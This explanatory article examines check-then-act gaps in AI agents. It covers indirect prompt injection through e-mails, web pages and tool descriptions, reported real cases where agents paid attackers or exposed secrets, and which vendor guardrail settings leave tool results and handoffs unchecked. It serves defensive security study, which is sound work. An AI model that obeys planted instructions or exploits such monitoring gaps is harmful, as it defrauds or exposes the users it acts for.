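# Check-then-act gaps in AI agents that validate input only once

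## How an agent works and where a single check sits

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads its input, chooses a step, calls a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. A check-then-act gap is a weakness in a system that checks something and acts later without accounting for what may have changed or arrived in between. Security engineers have known about such gaps in ordinary software for decades. Agents are especially prone to them because they take in new material at every step, while many of the systems around them inspect only the first input.

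A guardrail is a program or second model outside the agent that can examine content or actions and stop them. An input check is a guardrail that examines the user's opening request, before the agent starts or while it is starting. It is easy to add and can reject a bad request before the agent acts. How reliable its verdict remains depends on what happens in the loop.

### The loop, step by step

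*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the loop used by OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The loop begins with a request, such as one for a diagram in a project's documentation. Before calling the model, the program that runs the agent assembles a list: general instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, the permissions in force, any standing user preferences, the folder the agent is working in, and finally the request. This list makes up the context, meaning all the text and images the model has when it decides on the next step.

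The model then produces either an answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read this file". The model cannot open the file itself, so the surrounding program carries out the call and appends the output, called the tool result, to the list. The program then sends the whole list back to the model, which uses it to make its next decision.

Codex almost never removes anything from the list. Each new version begins with an exact copy of the old one, largely because that lets the server reuse earlier computation. If the user changes the approval settings halfway through, Codex adds a message with the new settings and leaves the old message in place. Codex replaces the list with a shorter version of the conversation so far only when the list is close to exceeding the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call.

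Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests in the first round and gets three failures. It reads two files in the second round, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth. The user typed one short sentence, and the tools supplied nearly everything else the model read. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, according to Anthropic, and Bolin says a single message can lead to hundreds. The rounds run without returning control to the developer's own code, although a developer can install hooks that intercept a tool call before it runs.

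GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that the model in the company's Copilot agent receives the full history on every call, including all earlier tool calls and their results. The model therefore processes the opening request again at each step, along with whatever has arrived since, but the input check examined that request by itself.

Tool calls also change things outside the conversation. Bolin notes that a programming agent's main output is often the code it writes on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. An effect is a lasting change of this kind, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. Effects can occur in any round, but the most important ones often come late, after the agent has read a lot of material.

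### Instructions and data in one stream

The items in the context carry labels. Codex gives each item a role and ranks the system's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Many agents have a further role for tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this role as intended to make the model use the text as information and never obey it. But in Anthropic's developer kit, tool results have the same message type as anything the user sends while the agent is running, so the type alone does not distinguish them.

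The deeper difficulty is that a label is only more text. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains. Current language models have no equivalent separation. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", so a complete fix may never be found.

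Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, treat the missing boundary between instructions and data as a design choice. A conventional model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A word gets the same embedding in an instruction as in a document the model is asked to summarise, so the model has to infer the difference from the surrounding text. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so that the difference is present from the first layer onward. On six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised a score for separating instructions from data by between 12 and 44 percentage points. A model scores well if it carries out a stray instruction placed among its instructions and ignores the same one placed in the data. On one set of planted instructions, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on the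 least favourable of four such sets it fell only from 45% to 36%. These tests were also single exchanges, without the long context that builds up during an agent's run. The approach looks promising, but while it helps the model tell data from instructions, it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions planted in the data.

Ye and colleagues tested how existing models use the role labels attached to their input. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four open models to detect which role a model attributes to a passage. Then they labelled user-style text as tool output. If the label determined the role, the classifiers should have identified the text almost entirely as a tool's. Instead, they gave a 76% to 88% probability that it was the user's and at most 20% that it was a tool's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from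 2% for the planted commands that the classifiers rated least likely to be the user's to 70% for those rated most likely.

Those figures need some care because they come from mid-sized models and the researchers deliberately varied the wording of the planted text. In another of their experiments, ordinary planted commands succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The dispute is over why models refuse. Ye and colleagues argue that models have memorised familiar attacks but still do not perceive where a text came from, in which case an unfamiliar phrasing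 may get through. OpenAI also wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the agent's user or operator exploits this weakness by planting instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent acts on them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, most discussion had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches web pages or e-mails lets strangers write into the model's context, and they compared processing such text to running a stranger's program. They also noticed that some systems of the time filtered what the user typed but not what the application fetched.

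David C gives the example of a job application. A recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The harmful instruction is in the CV, not in the recruiter's request.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. One site posed as the documentation of a programming library and carried hidden text instructing agents to buy a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker. Zscaler ran its own test agent against the site with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment, which is a high rate for software with access to money. The other site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two models judged it genuine when they had no trusted reference for the real service, but none did once the researchers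 added one to the context.

Attackers also plant text in e-mails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages, found by the security company Barracuda, that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Planted text doesn't have to look like a command. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, and gives an example from 2025 that reads like a routine follow-up between colleagues about a restructuring. The attack worked half the time in a test where the user had asked for research into the day's e-mails about a new employee process. An input check would have had no reason to object to that request.

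### The Unix file race

Planted text can make an earlier check lose its value. An older problem can do the same without a language model, and the standard example comes from Unix.

Some Unix programs run with administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user names. Because the program could write to any file on the machine, it first checks with the operating system whether the user may write to the file with that name. If so, it opens the file by name and writes to it. But between the check and the opening, the user could make the name point to a different file, such as the one that holds the system's passwords. The program would then write to that file, even though it had checked the user's permission only for the first one.

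This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes it as occurring when a program checks a characteristic of an object and then acts as if that characteristic still holds, when it does not. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if there is an interval between the check and the action during which they can change what the check relied on. Path names are prone to this problem because the system looks up the name again at each use, whereas a file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to one file.

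The interval between check and action does no harm if the file sits in a folder that no untrusted user can alter. Where an outsider can interfere, checking the same name again may not help much, since the name can change again. Bishop and Dilger's prototype analyser flagged 24 suspicious pairs of operations in the mail program sendmail, and inspection showed that five contained a real interval. The repair for the one they reported to sendmail's author was to act through the file's handle instead of its name. This is an example of binding, which means tying a check to one exact object so that it cannot be applied to another.

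Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to AI agents. The gap here is the time between an agent reading the state of something in one tool call and relying on it in a later one. They treated prompt injection as a separate problem and left it out of their tests. That is reasonable for an experiment, but an agent working on the open web has to cope with both.

### An invented example

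In an invented example, the office manager at a small architecture firm asks an AI purchasing assistant to renew the licence for the firm's drawing software if the price is at most $600. The request passes an input check. By the time the assistant pays, twelve items have entered its context, not counting the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions.

| Order | Item | Kind | Where the content comes from |
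|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renew the licence if the price is at most $600 | Opening request | Office manager |
| 2 | How the firm paid this supplier last year | Stored note | The assistant, in an earlier session |
| 3 | Product, number of seats, expiry date | Tool result | The firm's licence database |
| 4 | Purchasing rules | Tool result | The firm's finance staff |
| 5 | List of e-mails that mention the software | Tool result | Various senders |
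| 6 | E-mail about the renewal | Tool result | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| 7 | Supplier's page, with a price of $540 | Tool result | The supplier's website |
| 8 | Charge it to the studio budget | Later user message | Office manager |
| 9 | Balance of the studio budget | Tool result | The firm's accounting system |
| 10 | Supplier's payment details | Tool result | The firm's supplier records |
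| 11 | Send the receipt to the accountant | Later user message | Office manager |
| 12 | Order summary | Tool result | The supplier's website |

The input check covered only item 1 of the twelve. Several of the others contain text written by people outside the firm, and the supplier can change the price on its page at any time. Item 1 sets the $600 limit, but the payment also depends on the price, the supplier's bank account and the budget balance, which all came in later. Passing the check therefore does not establish that any of these three is correct.

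## Two kinds of gap: the checked thing changes, or something new arrives

The architecture firm's purchasing assistant can make a bad payment in two ways, even though the office manager's request was harmless. The supplier may raise the price after the assistant checks it but before the assistant pays. Or the e-mail about the renewal, which stays the same throughout but is never examined by a guardrail, may contain an instruction to pay into a different bank account.

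The changing price is a TOCTOU flaw, like the Unix file race. The e-mail is late content, meaning content that enters the context after the last check that could have covered it. Whether late content also counts as a TOCTOU flaw is debatable, and the answer affects which repairs can work.

### A checked fact changes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an exact condition for agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent looks at a page, often takes several seconds to choose an action, and then applies the action to the live page, which may have changed in the meantime. The condition uses a function, Bind(a, s), for the concrete element or value that an action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s is the state when the agent looked and s′ the state when it acts, a flaw occurs when

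s ≠ s′ and Bind(a, s) ≠ Bind(a, s′).

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now applies to a different target.

Suppose the assistant reads a price of $540 on the supplier's page, compares it with the $600 limit, and decides to press the order button. Pressing it then would buy the licence for $540, but if the site updates the price to $640 first, the same press buys it for $640. Both parts of the condition hold. The assistant has broken the manager's limit, although its comparison was correct at the time.

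The second part of the condition implies the first, since an action can't acquire a new target on a page that hasn't changed. It also rules out harmless changes, such as a new picture in a banner. But a price rise from $540 to $560 meets the condition, even though the manager would have accepted $560. The condition covers cases where the agent acted on something other than what it had seen, whether or not harm followed.

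Read strictly, Jiang and colleagues' definition also misses changes that affect whether an action can succeed but leave its target the same. Suppose a colleague spends most of the studio budget just after the assistant reads the balance. The payment still goes to the same supplier, at the same price, from the same budget, but the budget can no longer cover it. Jiang and colleagues list account balances among the values that may change, so they evidently intend a broad reading. Lilienthal and Hong define a flaw more broadly, as any case where the next action runs on a different state from the one the agent assumed. Their definition includes the change in balance, but also changes that make no difference.

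*CWE-367* falls between the other two wordings. It is the TOCTOU entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. It requires a change that invalidates the result of the check. The overspent budget qualifies because the balance was enough at the check but not at the payment. A rise to $560 doesn't qualify because the price is still under $600. This wording seems the most useful of the three for an agent that works within limits set by a user.

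### Something new arrives

Gaps caused by late content need a definition that doesn't require the checked input to change. Let L be everything that entered the context between the last relevant check and the action. A gap exists if the action depends on something in L and no other check covers L.

With only an input check, K is the manager's opening request and L is the other eleven items in the table of the assistant's context. Late content is not necessarily hostile, since two of the eleven items are further messages from the manager and several more come from the firm's own records. Whether an item is late depends on which checks the firm runs. If the firm adds a filter that checks web pages before they reach the model, the supplier's price page and order summary are no longer late, and nine late items remain.

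Nothing in K has to change. In an agent like Codex, the request that passed the check is normally still in the context, word for word, when the agent acts.

One item can cause both problems. The supplier's page is late content because no guardrail examined it, and the price on it can change after the assistant reads the page. A filter would deal with any instructions it recognised there, but the price could still change.

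### The argument that injection is a TOCTOU flaw

In indirect prompt injection, the late content includes instructions that an outsider planted. One can argue that this is a TOCTOU flaw as follows.

1. The input check approved a context, made up of the operator's instructions and the user's request.
2. The context that drives the harmful action is a different one, because it also contains the planted text.
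3. Approval of one context does not extend to another.
4. The system therefore acted on a stale approval, as in any TOCTOU flaw.

Premise 2 is true of any agent that reads the planted text and acts on it. Premise 3 is well supported. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds. The causes include a finished task, a change in the user's instructions and a corrupted context. A call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Setting an expiry date on the agent's credentials only partly helps, because they may outlast the task they were meant for.

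Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make nearly this whole argument in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. They want a system to check at every step who issued the command, whether the overall objective is approved, whether the action serves that objective, and whether information stays within its proper boundaries. Checking only at the start isn't enough, because a request can pass all four checks when the user makes it and still lead to violations once outside material enters, as in their standard example, indirect prompt injection.

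The problem is premise 1. If the input check approved the opening request, that approval is still correct when the assistant pays, because the request is unchanged and still harmless. The approval could become outdated only if it applied to the whole context, which the check never examined. The system's designers may have treated the approval as permission for everything that followed, but that would have been a mistake from the start, because the check covered only the opening request.

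### The objection that nothing changed

MITRE classifies TOCTOU as a race condition, a flaw whose outcome depends on the timing of events. A planted e-mail doesn't have to arrive at a particular moment. It may have been in the mailbox for a week before the manager typed the request, and a faster assistant would be just as exposed to it.

It helps to imagine freezing the outside world at the moment of the check, so that no price, balance, file or mailbox can change until the assistant has finished. The problem with the price disappears, because $540 remains $540. The injection is unaffected, because the e-mail is already there and the assistant has yet to read it. (An e-mail that arrived after the freeze would do no harm, but an attacker can avoid that by sending it early.)

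A defender of the TOCTOU reading can reply that the context changed. The context is a single list whose state differs between the check and the payment, and "pay the supplier" now leads to a different account. If the context takes the place of the web page, the condition from Jiang and colleagues seems to hold.

Counting growth of the context as the change formally works, but it also covers normal operation. The firm's own record of the supplier's payment details arrives after the check and determines where the money goes, and the assistant has to read it before it can pay anyone. That record would meet the condition just as the planted e-mail does, so the condition would no longer identify a flaw. The classic remedy would also be useless, because locking the context between check and use would stop the agent from reading anything. Jiang and colleagues place prompt injection outside the scope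 of their work.

### Complete mediation

The alternative diagnosis is that the system failed to check something it should have. Complete mediation, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also concluded that designers should be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update remembered results whenever authority changes.

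That warning about remembered results also covers the changing price. The manager authorised a payment of at most $600, so an assistant that relies on an old price reading is relying on a remembered answer about whether the payment is within its authority. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) makes this connection for agents. It proposes a check at the final point before an effect, covering things like who is acting, under what authority and policy, and whether untrusted data is involved, and calls this "a form of semantic complete mediation". On this view, a TOCTOU flaw is one way to violate complete mediation and late content is another. This seems the better account, since it explains what the two have in common without treating late content as a race condition.

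The fit is imperfect, however, because Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind programs requesting access to stored information. In the e-mail case, the assistant has permission to read the mailbox and make payments, so a monitor that checked only those permissions would allow both. The monitor lacks information about the source of the request. The assistant issues the payment order, but an outsider's text prompted it. Siu and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy, an old term for a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. Checking every access therefore helps with injection only if the check takes account of where the request came from.

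MITRE's catalogue doesn't settle the classification. Its entry *CWE-638*, "Not Using Complete Mediation", describes a product that doesn't check access every time someone uses a resource, which can cause trouble if that person's rights change. This is closer to a stale permission than to a planted e-mail. But one of the entry's examples fits late content very well. A developer writes separate validation code for each part of a web application and misses "a parameter here or a cookie there". The suggested remedy is to send all input through one central point. The entry also belongs, with CWE-367, to a grouping called "Race Condition Window", so a reader could cite the catalogue to support treating both problems as matters of timing.

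A third candidate is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, which covers prompt injection itself and classes it as a form of command injection, where outside input becomes part of a command. But according to a note in the entry, the root cause may be a different weakness when the prompt includes third-party material that the system should not have trusted. The note lists indirect prompt injection as a possible case.

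Researchers have mostly studied the subjects separately. In a July 2026 literature review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi sorted 39 papers into 17 categories and placed only two under TOCTOU. One was the study by Lilienthal and Hong, and the other concerned browser agents. TOCTOU was among the search terms, so the number isn't small because Rashidi failed to look for it. But the review left out defences that work purely on text and put each paper in only one category, so the count is a poor measure of how much work on prompt injection exists.

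Rashidi also looked for the design faults behind the categories. The review placed papers on the foundations of prompt injection under the lack of separation between untrusted content and instructions, and the TOCTOU papers under authorisation that a system checks once and never rechecks. This is one reviewer's interpretation, as the review acknowledges, but it agrees with the objection.

The review finds both faults described in research on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and call tools. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads, and an attacker can put instructions in it. The agent's software may also validate the description once and trust it on every later call. Rashidi found that papers on malicious tool descriptions and papers on TOCTOU did not cite one another, even though checking again just before use might help with both.

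### What each diagnosis implies for the repair

Shortening the delay between check and action helps against a changing price, because the price has less time to change on its own or be changed by an attacker. Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tools so that the second ran straight after the first, with no model reasoning in between. This cut the average delay from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. However, MITRE warns that limiting the time "will not fix the problem" and only makes an attack harder to carry out.

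The real fix is to make the check and the action atomic (a single indivisible operation), or to lock the object before checking it. For example, the firm's order might include a $600 limit, so that the supplier's system refuses to sell at a higher price. The price the assistant read earlier would then no longer matter. Ordinary web pages support neither approach. Jiang and colleagues explain that a browser has no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while the program decides what to do.

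None of this helps with the planted e-mail. Even with no delay, the agent would still have read text that no check covered. Moving the input check to just before the payment would not help either if it still covered only the opening request. Handling content that arrives late requires checks that also cover what the agent reads and does.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the 1975 principle in a proposed design that checks every access attempt, not only the first, and uses a firewall to intercept everything that goes into or out of an agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) splits the requirement into two assumptions. The first, complete mediation, is that the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, which decides one request at a time. The second, which the paper calls mediated reads, is that untrusted content enters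 the context only after the monitor has allowed the read. A program can satisfy both if it runs every tool call and fetch for the agent and checks each one first. These assumptions fail if the agent carries over memories from earlier sessions or operates a browser that the monitor does not control.

Many systems in use don't go this far. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each call. In the firm's case, such a framework would decide at the start whether the assistant may use the payment tool, then let it pay any account.

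Checking more inputs does not remove the need to recheck them before acting. The supplier's page may have been accurate when a filter read it, and the price may have gone up a minute later. A system that acts on changing facts and also reads text from strangers needs both wider coverage and fresh checks.

### Older flaws and their agent forms

Other long-standing flaws have counterparts in agents, and most come with a standard remedy.

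| Classic flaw | Agent form | Standard fix |
|---|---|---|
| File race | Price changes after the agent reads it | Atomic check and action |
| Changed approval target | Script changes after the user approves it | Bind approval to exact content |
| Stored (second-order) injection | Planted text waits in the agent's memory | Check provenance label at use |
| Unchecked alternate channel | Agent acts through an unmonitored browser | Send everything through one monitor |
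| Check finishing after the act | Project code runs before the user trusts it | Hold effects until the check ends |

A changed approval target is a TOCTOU flaw in the strict sense. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the examples of an approved script that someone rewrites and a link that someone points at a different file, and it treats an approval withdrawn before the effect the same way. It also describes a subtler failure. An approver grants approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the approver grants approval 4 for that version but later revokes it, while approval 3 remains in force. If the system checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current version, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, yet no valid approval covers version 8. Both results are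 current, so a shorter delay wouldn't help. The system needs to bind each approval to its version and accept it only for that version.

In stored injection, the late content stays in place for longer. In the database version, a program safely saves an attacker's text, and another part of the program later inserts it into a command, assuming that anything already in the database is safe. In agents, the store may be a memory file that persists across sessions. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes a defense based on provenance labels, which are records, kept outside the model, of where each piece of data came from and how far to trust it. The system updates the labels as data moves and checks them before any action with outside consequences. It treats unlabeled data as untrusted, so a missing label leads to a refusal rather than an unchecked action.

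MITRE's catalogue lists the unchecked alternate channel as a subtype of incomplete mediation. A typical case is a web application that checks permissions on its main pages but not on a library file that a visitor can request directly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also counts a side channel around an agent's monitor as incomplete mediation. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor attached to the tool-calling step detects only the actions that an agent declares there, and instead places its monitor at the boundary where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment.

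A check that finishes after the act is the hardest to classify. Rashidi reports that versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, which received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Rashidi regards it as a TOCTOU race. Timing did matter, but incomplete mediation describes the flaw better, because the program acted before the user had answered and there was no earlier verdict that could become outdated. A guardrail that examines a request while the agent is already working on it poses the same danger, unless the system holds back all effects until the guardrail has finished.

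### A permission has an answer, but hostility is a guess

Both diagnoses rest on the assumption that the check is correct when it runs. That holds for the Unix file race, because the operating system keeps a record of who may write to which file. Comparing a price with a $600 limit gives an equally definite answer.

When checking for hostile instructions, there is no such record to compare against. Siu and colleagues examined the planted tasks in AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, and WASP, a similar suite for web agents. For each of the 45 planted tasks, one of the researchers was able to think of an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. An instruction to change the recipient of a recurring payment, for example, might come from an attacker or from a tenant whose landlord has a new account. Siu and colleagues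 conclude that improvements in text classifiers will reach a limit, because text can't establish who had the authority to write it.

The exercise is limited because a single person judged what counted as plausible, and because the scenarios concern the requested actions more than the exact wording of the planted text, which may well look suspicious. A classifier can make useful use of such clues, but its verdict is still an estimate, even if it runs at every step or immediately before the payment. So an agent can check everything it reads without delay and still accept the e-mail with the wrong bank account.

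Checking the source of a request instead of its wording avoids only part of this problem. A system can record which items came from the manager and which from a stranger, but according to *Kairos*, whether an effect is authorised often depends on provenance the monitor can only approximate and on intentions nobody can fully specify in advance. The manager, for example, did want the assistant to act on information from the supplier. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

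## Tool results and retrieved pages that no check reads

A guardrail can catch the e-mail with the wrong bank account only if it checks the e-mail, and in many documented set-ups it never does. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all sell agent-building products that offer ways to check tool results, but the simplest settings check only the user's input and the agent's final answer. Developers have to know that the checks on tool results exist and turn them on.

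### What the simplest settings cover

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for writing agents in JavaScript or Python. *Guardrails*, the JavaScript guide as of March 2026, describes an input guardrail that runs on the user's initial input and an output guardrail that runs on the final answer. A developer can also attach a tool guardrail to an individual tool, which runs every time the agent calls that tool and can stop the call or replace its result.

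Microsoft's Foundry platform has four "intervention points" at which a guardrail can scan for a risk: the user's input, the call an agent proposes to make to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. In June 2026, Microsoft still labeled both tool points, and agent guardrails as a whole, as previews, meaning they were available before general release. Agent guardrails worked only for agents built in Foundry's own agent service, so an agent built elsewhere and then registered with Foundry got none of this scanning.

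Bedrock Guardrails, a product of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can check conversations that programs send to models on the Bedrock service through an interface called Converse. As of November 2026, AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says that a guardrail evaluates the text of prompts and replies there, but not tool results, the tool descriptions that the program sends, or the arguments that the model writes for a tool call. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, HKU SPACE's copy of an AWS guide, describes a similar limit in Amazon's ready-made agent service, where the guardrail checks the user's input and the agent's final answer but not tool input or output.

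AWS calls this protection of the "model boundary". *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a 2026 post on the AWS security blog, says that "Guardrails cover what the model sees". This overstates the coverage, at least for Converse, where the model sees tool results but the guardrail skips the field that holds them. A developer who read only the post might expect the guardrail to examine a hostile web page on the next call to the model.

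The table below applies these settings to the architecture firm's assistant. It assumes a single agent that uses tools the firm wrote to fetch its stored note, the e-mails and the firm's records, and a ready-made browsing tool to visit the supplier's website. It also assumes that each later message from the office manager starts a new run, in which the input check reads only that message. The "simplest settings" column covers an input guardrail in OpenAI's SDK, a Foundry guardrail set to user input and output, and a Bedrock guardrail on Converse, which all give the same result.

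| Item | Simplest settings | OpenAI with tool guardrails | Foundry with both tool points | Bedrock with AWS's added hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening request | Input check | Input guardrail | User input | Inbound hook |
| 2. Stored note | None | Tool guardrail | Tool response | After-tool hook |
| 3. Licence record | None | Tool guardrail | Tool response | After-tool hook |
| 4. Purchasing rules | None | Tool guardrail | Tool response | After-tool hook |
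| 5. List of e-mails | None | Tool guardrail | Tool response | After-tool hook |
| 6. E-mail about the renewal | None | Tool guardrail | Tool response | After-tool hook |
| 7. Supplier's page | None | None | Tool response | After-tool hook |
| 8. Message about the budget | Input check | Input guardrail | User input | Inbound hook |
| 9. Budget balance | None | Tool guardrail | Tool response | After-tool hook |
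| 10. Payment details | None | Tool guardrail | Tool response | After-tool hook |
| 11. Message about the receipt | Input check | Input guardrail | User input | Inbound hook |
| 12. Order summary | None | None | Tool response | After-tool hook |
| The payment call itself | None | Tool guardrail | Tool call | Before-tool hook |

The simplest settings cover three of the twelve items, all typed by the office manager, who has the least reason to defraud the firm. No check examines the payment or the four items that contain text from outside (5, 6, 7 and 12).

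### Gaps that remain after adding tool checks

Tool guardrails in OpenAI's SDK raise the number of checked items to ten. The other two, the supplier's page and the order summary, both come from outside the firm. They go unchecked because tool guardrails work only on function tools, whose code the developer supplies. According to OpenAI's March guide, the guardrails do not apply to hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's side, or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. Arcjet, a security company with a competing product, reviewed OpenAI's documentation on September 25, 2026 and found the same exclusions, although tools on a local MCP server could have guardrails by then.

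The exclusions affect actions as well as reading. If the assistant pays through a payment tool that the firm wrote, a tool guardrail can inspect the account and the amount first. If it pays by pressing the order button with the built-in computer tool, no tool guardrail runs. OpenAI also offers a way to pause the run until a person approves a shell command, edit or other sensitive action. That helps with the action, but an approval given beforehand can't cover the text the tool returns.

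In Foundry, gaps are more likely to come from configuration. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its model, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's completely. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose new guardrail scans for violence in user input and final output but not in tool traffic. Foundry then doesn't scan the agent's tool traffic for violence, even if the model's guardrail includes that control.

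Prompt Shields, the Foundry feature that looks for planted instructions, includes a detector for "document attacks". According to Microsoft, the detector can run on user input and on tool responses, and the developer chooses where it runs. A developer can therefore turn on a defence against indirect prompt injection but leave out tool results, where most of the outside text arrives in the purchasing example. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for shields that miss an expected attack includes checking for this mistake.

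A guided set-up reduces the risk. Developers indicate whether their agent calls external tools, and Microsoft says that if they answer yes, Foundry enables validation of tool responses and spotlighting. Spotlighting converts documents into base-64, a plain encoding of text as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than its instructions. But Microsoft's June list of controls marks spotlighting as unavailable for agents, and assigning a control that agents don't support has no effect. Unless Microsoft has changed this since, a developer who answers yes gets validation of tool responses but not spotlighting.

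In Bedrock, developers can wrap text in a marker called guardContent to have the guardrail assess it. If the marker appears anywhere in the messages, the guardrail generally skips every message block without one, though AWS says this depends on which filters are in use. AWS suggests using the marker to assess only the latest message in a conversation. This avoids paying to re-examine old text, but if the program pastes a retrieved document into the conversation outside the marker, the document may go unexamined even though it is ordinary message text. The guardrail also skips the system prompt unless it is marked.

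### Two cases in which protection covered some tools

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. A developer using it may ask an AI agent for help with a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a description written by the proposer. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden instructions in that description could manipulate the agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions. Microsoft had already applied spotlighting to the tools that read wikis and pipelines (automated build and test jobs), but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report.

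Microsoft knew that text from a project could carry instructions and had chosen a way to handle such text, but it added this defence to each tool separately and left one tool out. That makes the case more informative than one in which the vendor had no defence.

Microsoft (2026) found a weakness with the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the Claude Code agent inside automated jobs on GitHub. The agent may process issue reports, pull request descriptions and comments from untrusted users, and the jobs often hold secrets, such as keys for publishing software. The action could strip these secrets from the environment of programs the agent launched, for instance through its command-line tool. The file-reading tool lacked equivalent protection, so hostile text could lead the agent to expose the secrets.

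Stripping secrets, unlike inspecting content, limits what the agent can reach after someone has fooled it. But both products protected some of the agent's tools and missed another that carried the same danger. MITRE's catalogue describes a similar mistake, in which a developer validates most of a web application's inputs but forgets a cookie. Tools are easy to add to an agent, and each new one is another chance to make this mistake.

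### Handoffs between agents

Many systems divide work among several agents. In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, which takes over. According to the late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output.

Suppose the architecture firm splits its assistant into three agents. A reception agent passes the manager's request to a buying agent, which reads the e-mails, compares prices and pays. The buying agent then hands over to a reporting agent, which writes the closing message. The firm's developer gives the buying agent an input guardrail and an output guardrail, but neither runs, because the buying agent is neither first nor last in the chain. The agent that reads nearly all the outside text and makes the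 payment therefore has only its tool guardrails, if it has any.

The handoff itself is also exempt from tool guardrails, according to the Japanese edition of the guide that OpenAI published in 2026, because the SDK presents it to the model as something like a tool but runs it by a separate route. In another arrangement the same edition covers, one agent stays in charge and calls the others as tools, but the function that turns an agent into a tool has no direct option for attaching a tool guardrail. OpenAI advises developers of such systems not to rely on the guardrails at either end and to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

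That is good advice, since every payment has to go through the payment tool, whichever agent orders it. It helps less with what agents read. If the buying agent reads a planted instruction and passes a summary to the reporting agent, the summary may carry the instruction with it. AWS warns in its 2026 post that checks at each agent's model boundary do not inspect the data that flows between agents at the tool layer.

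### Checks that finish after the agent has started

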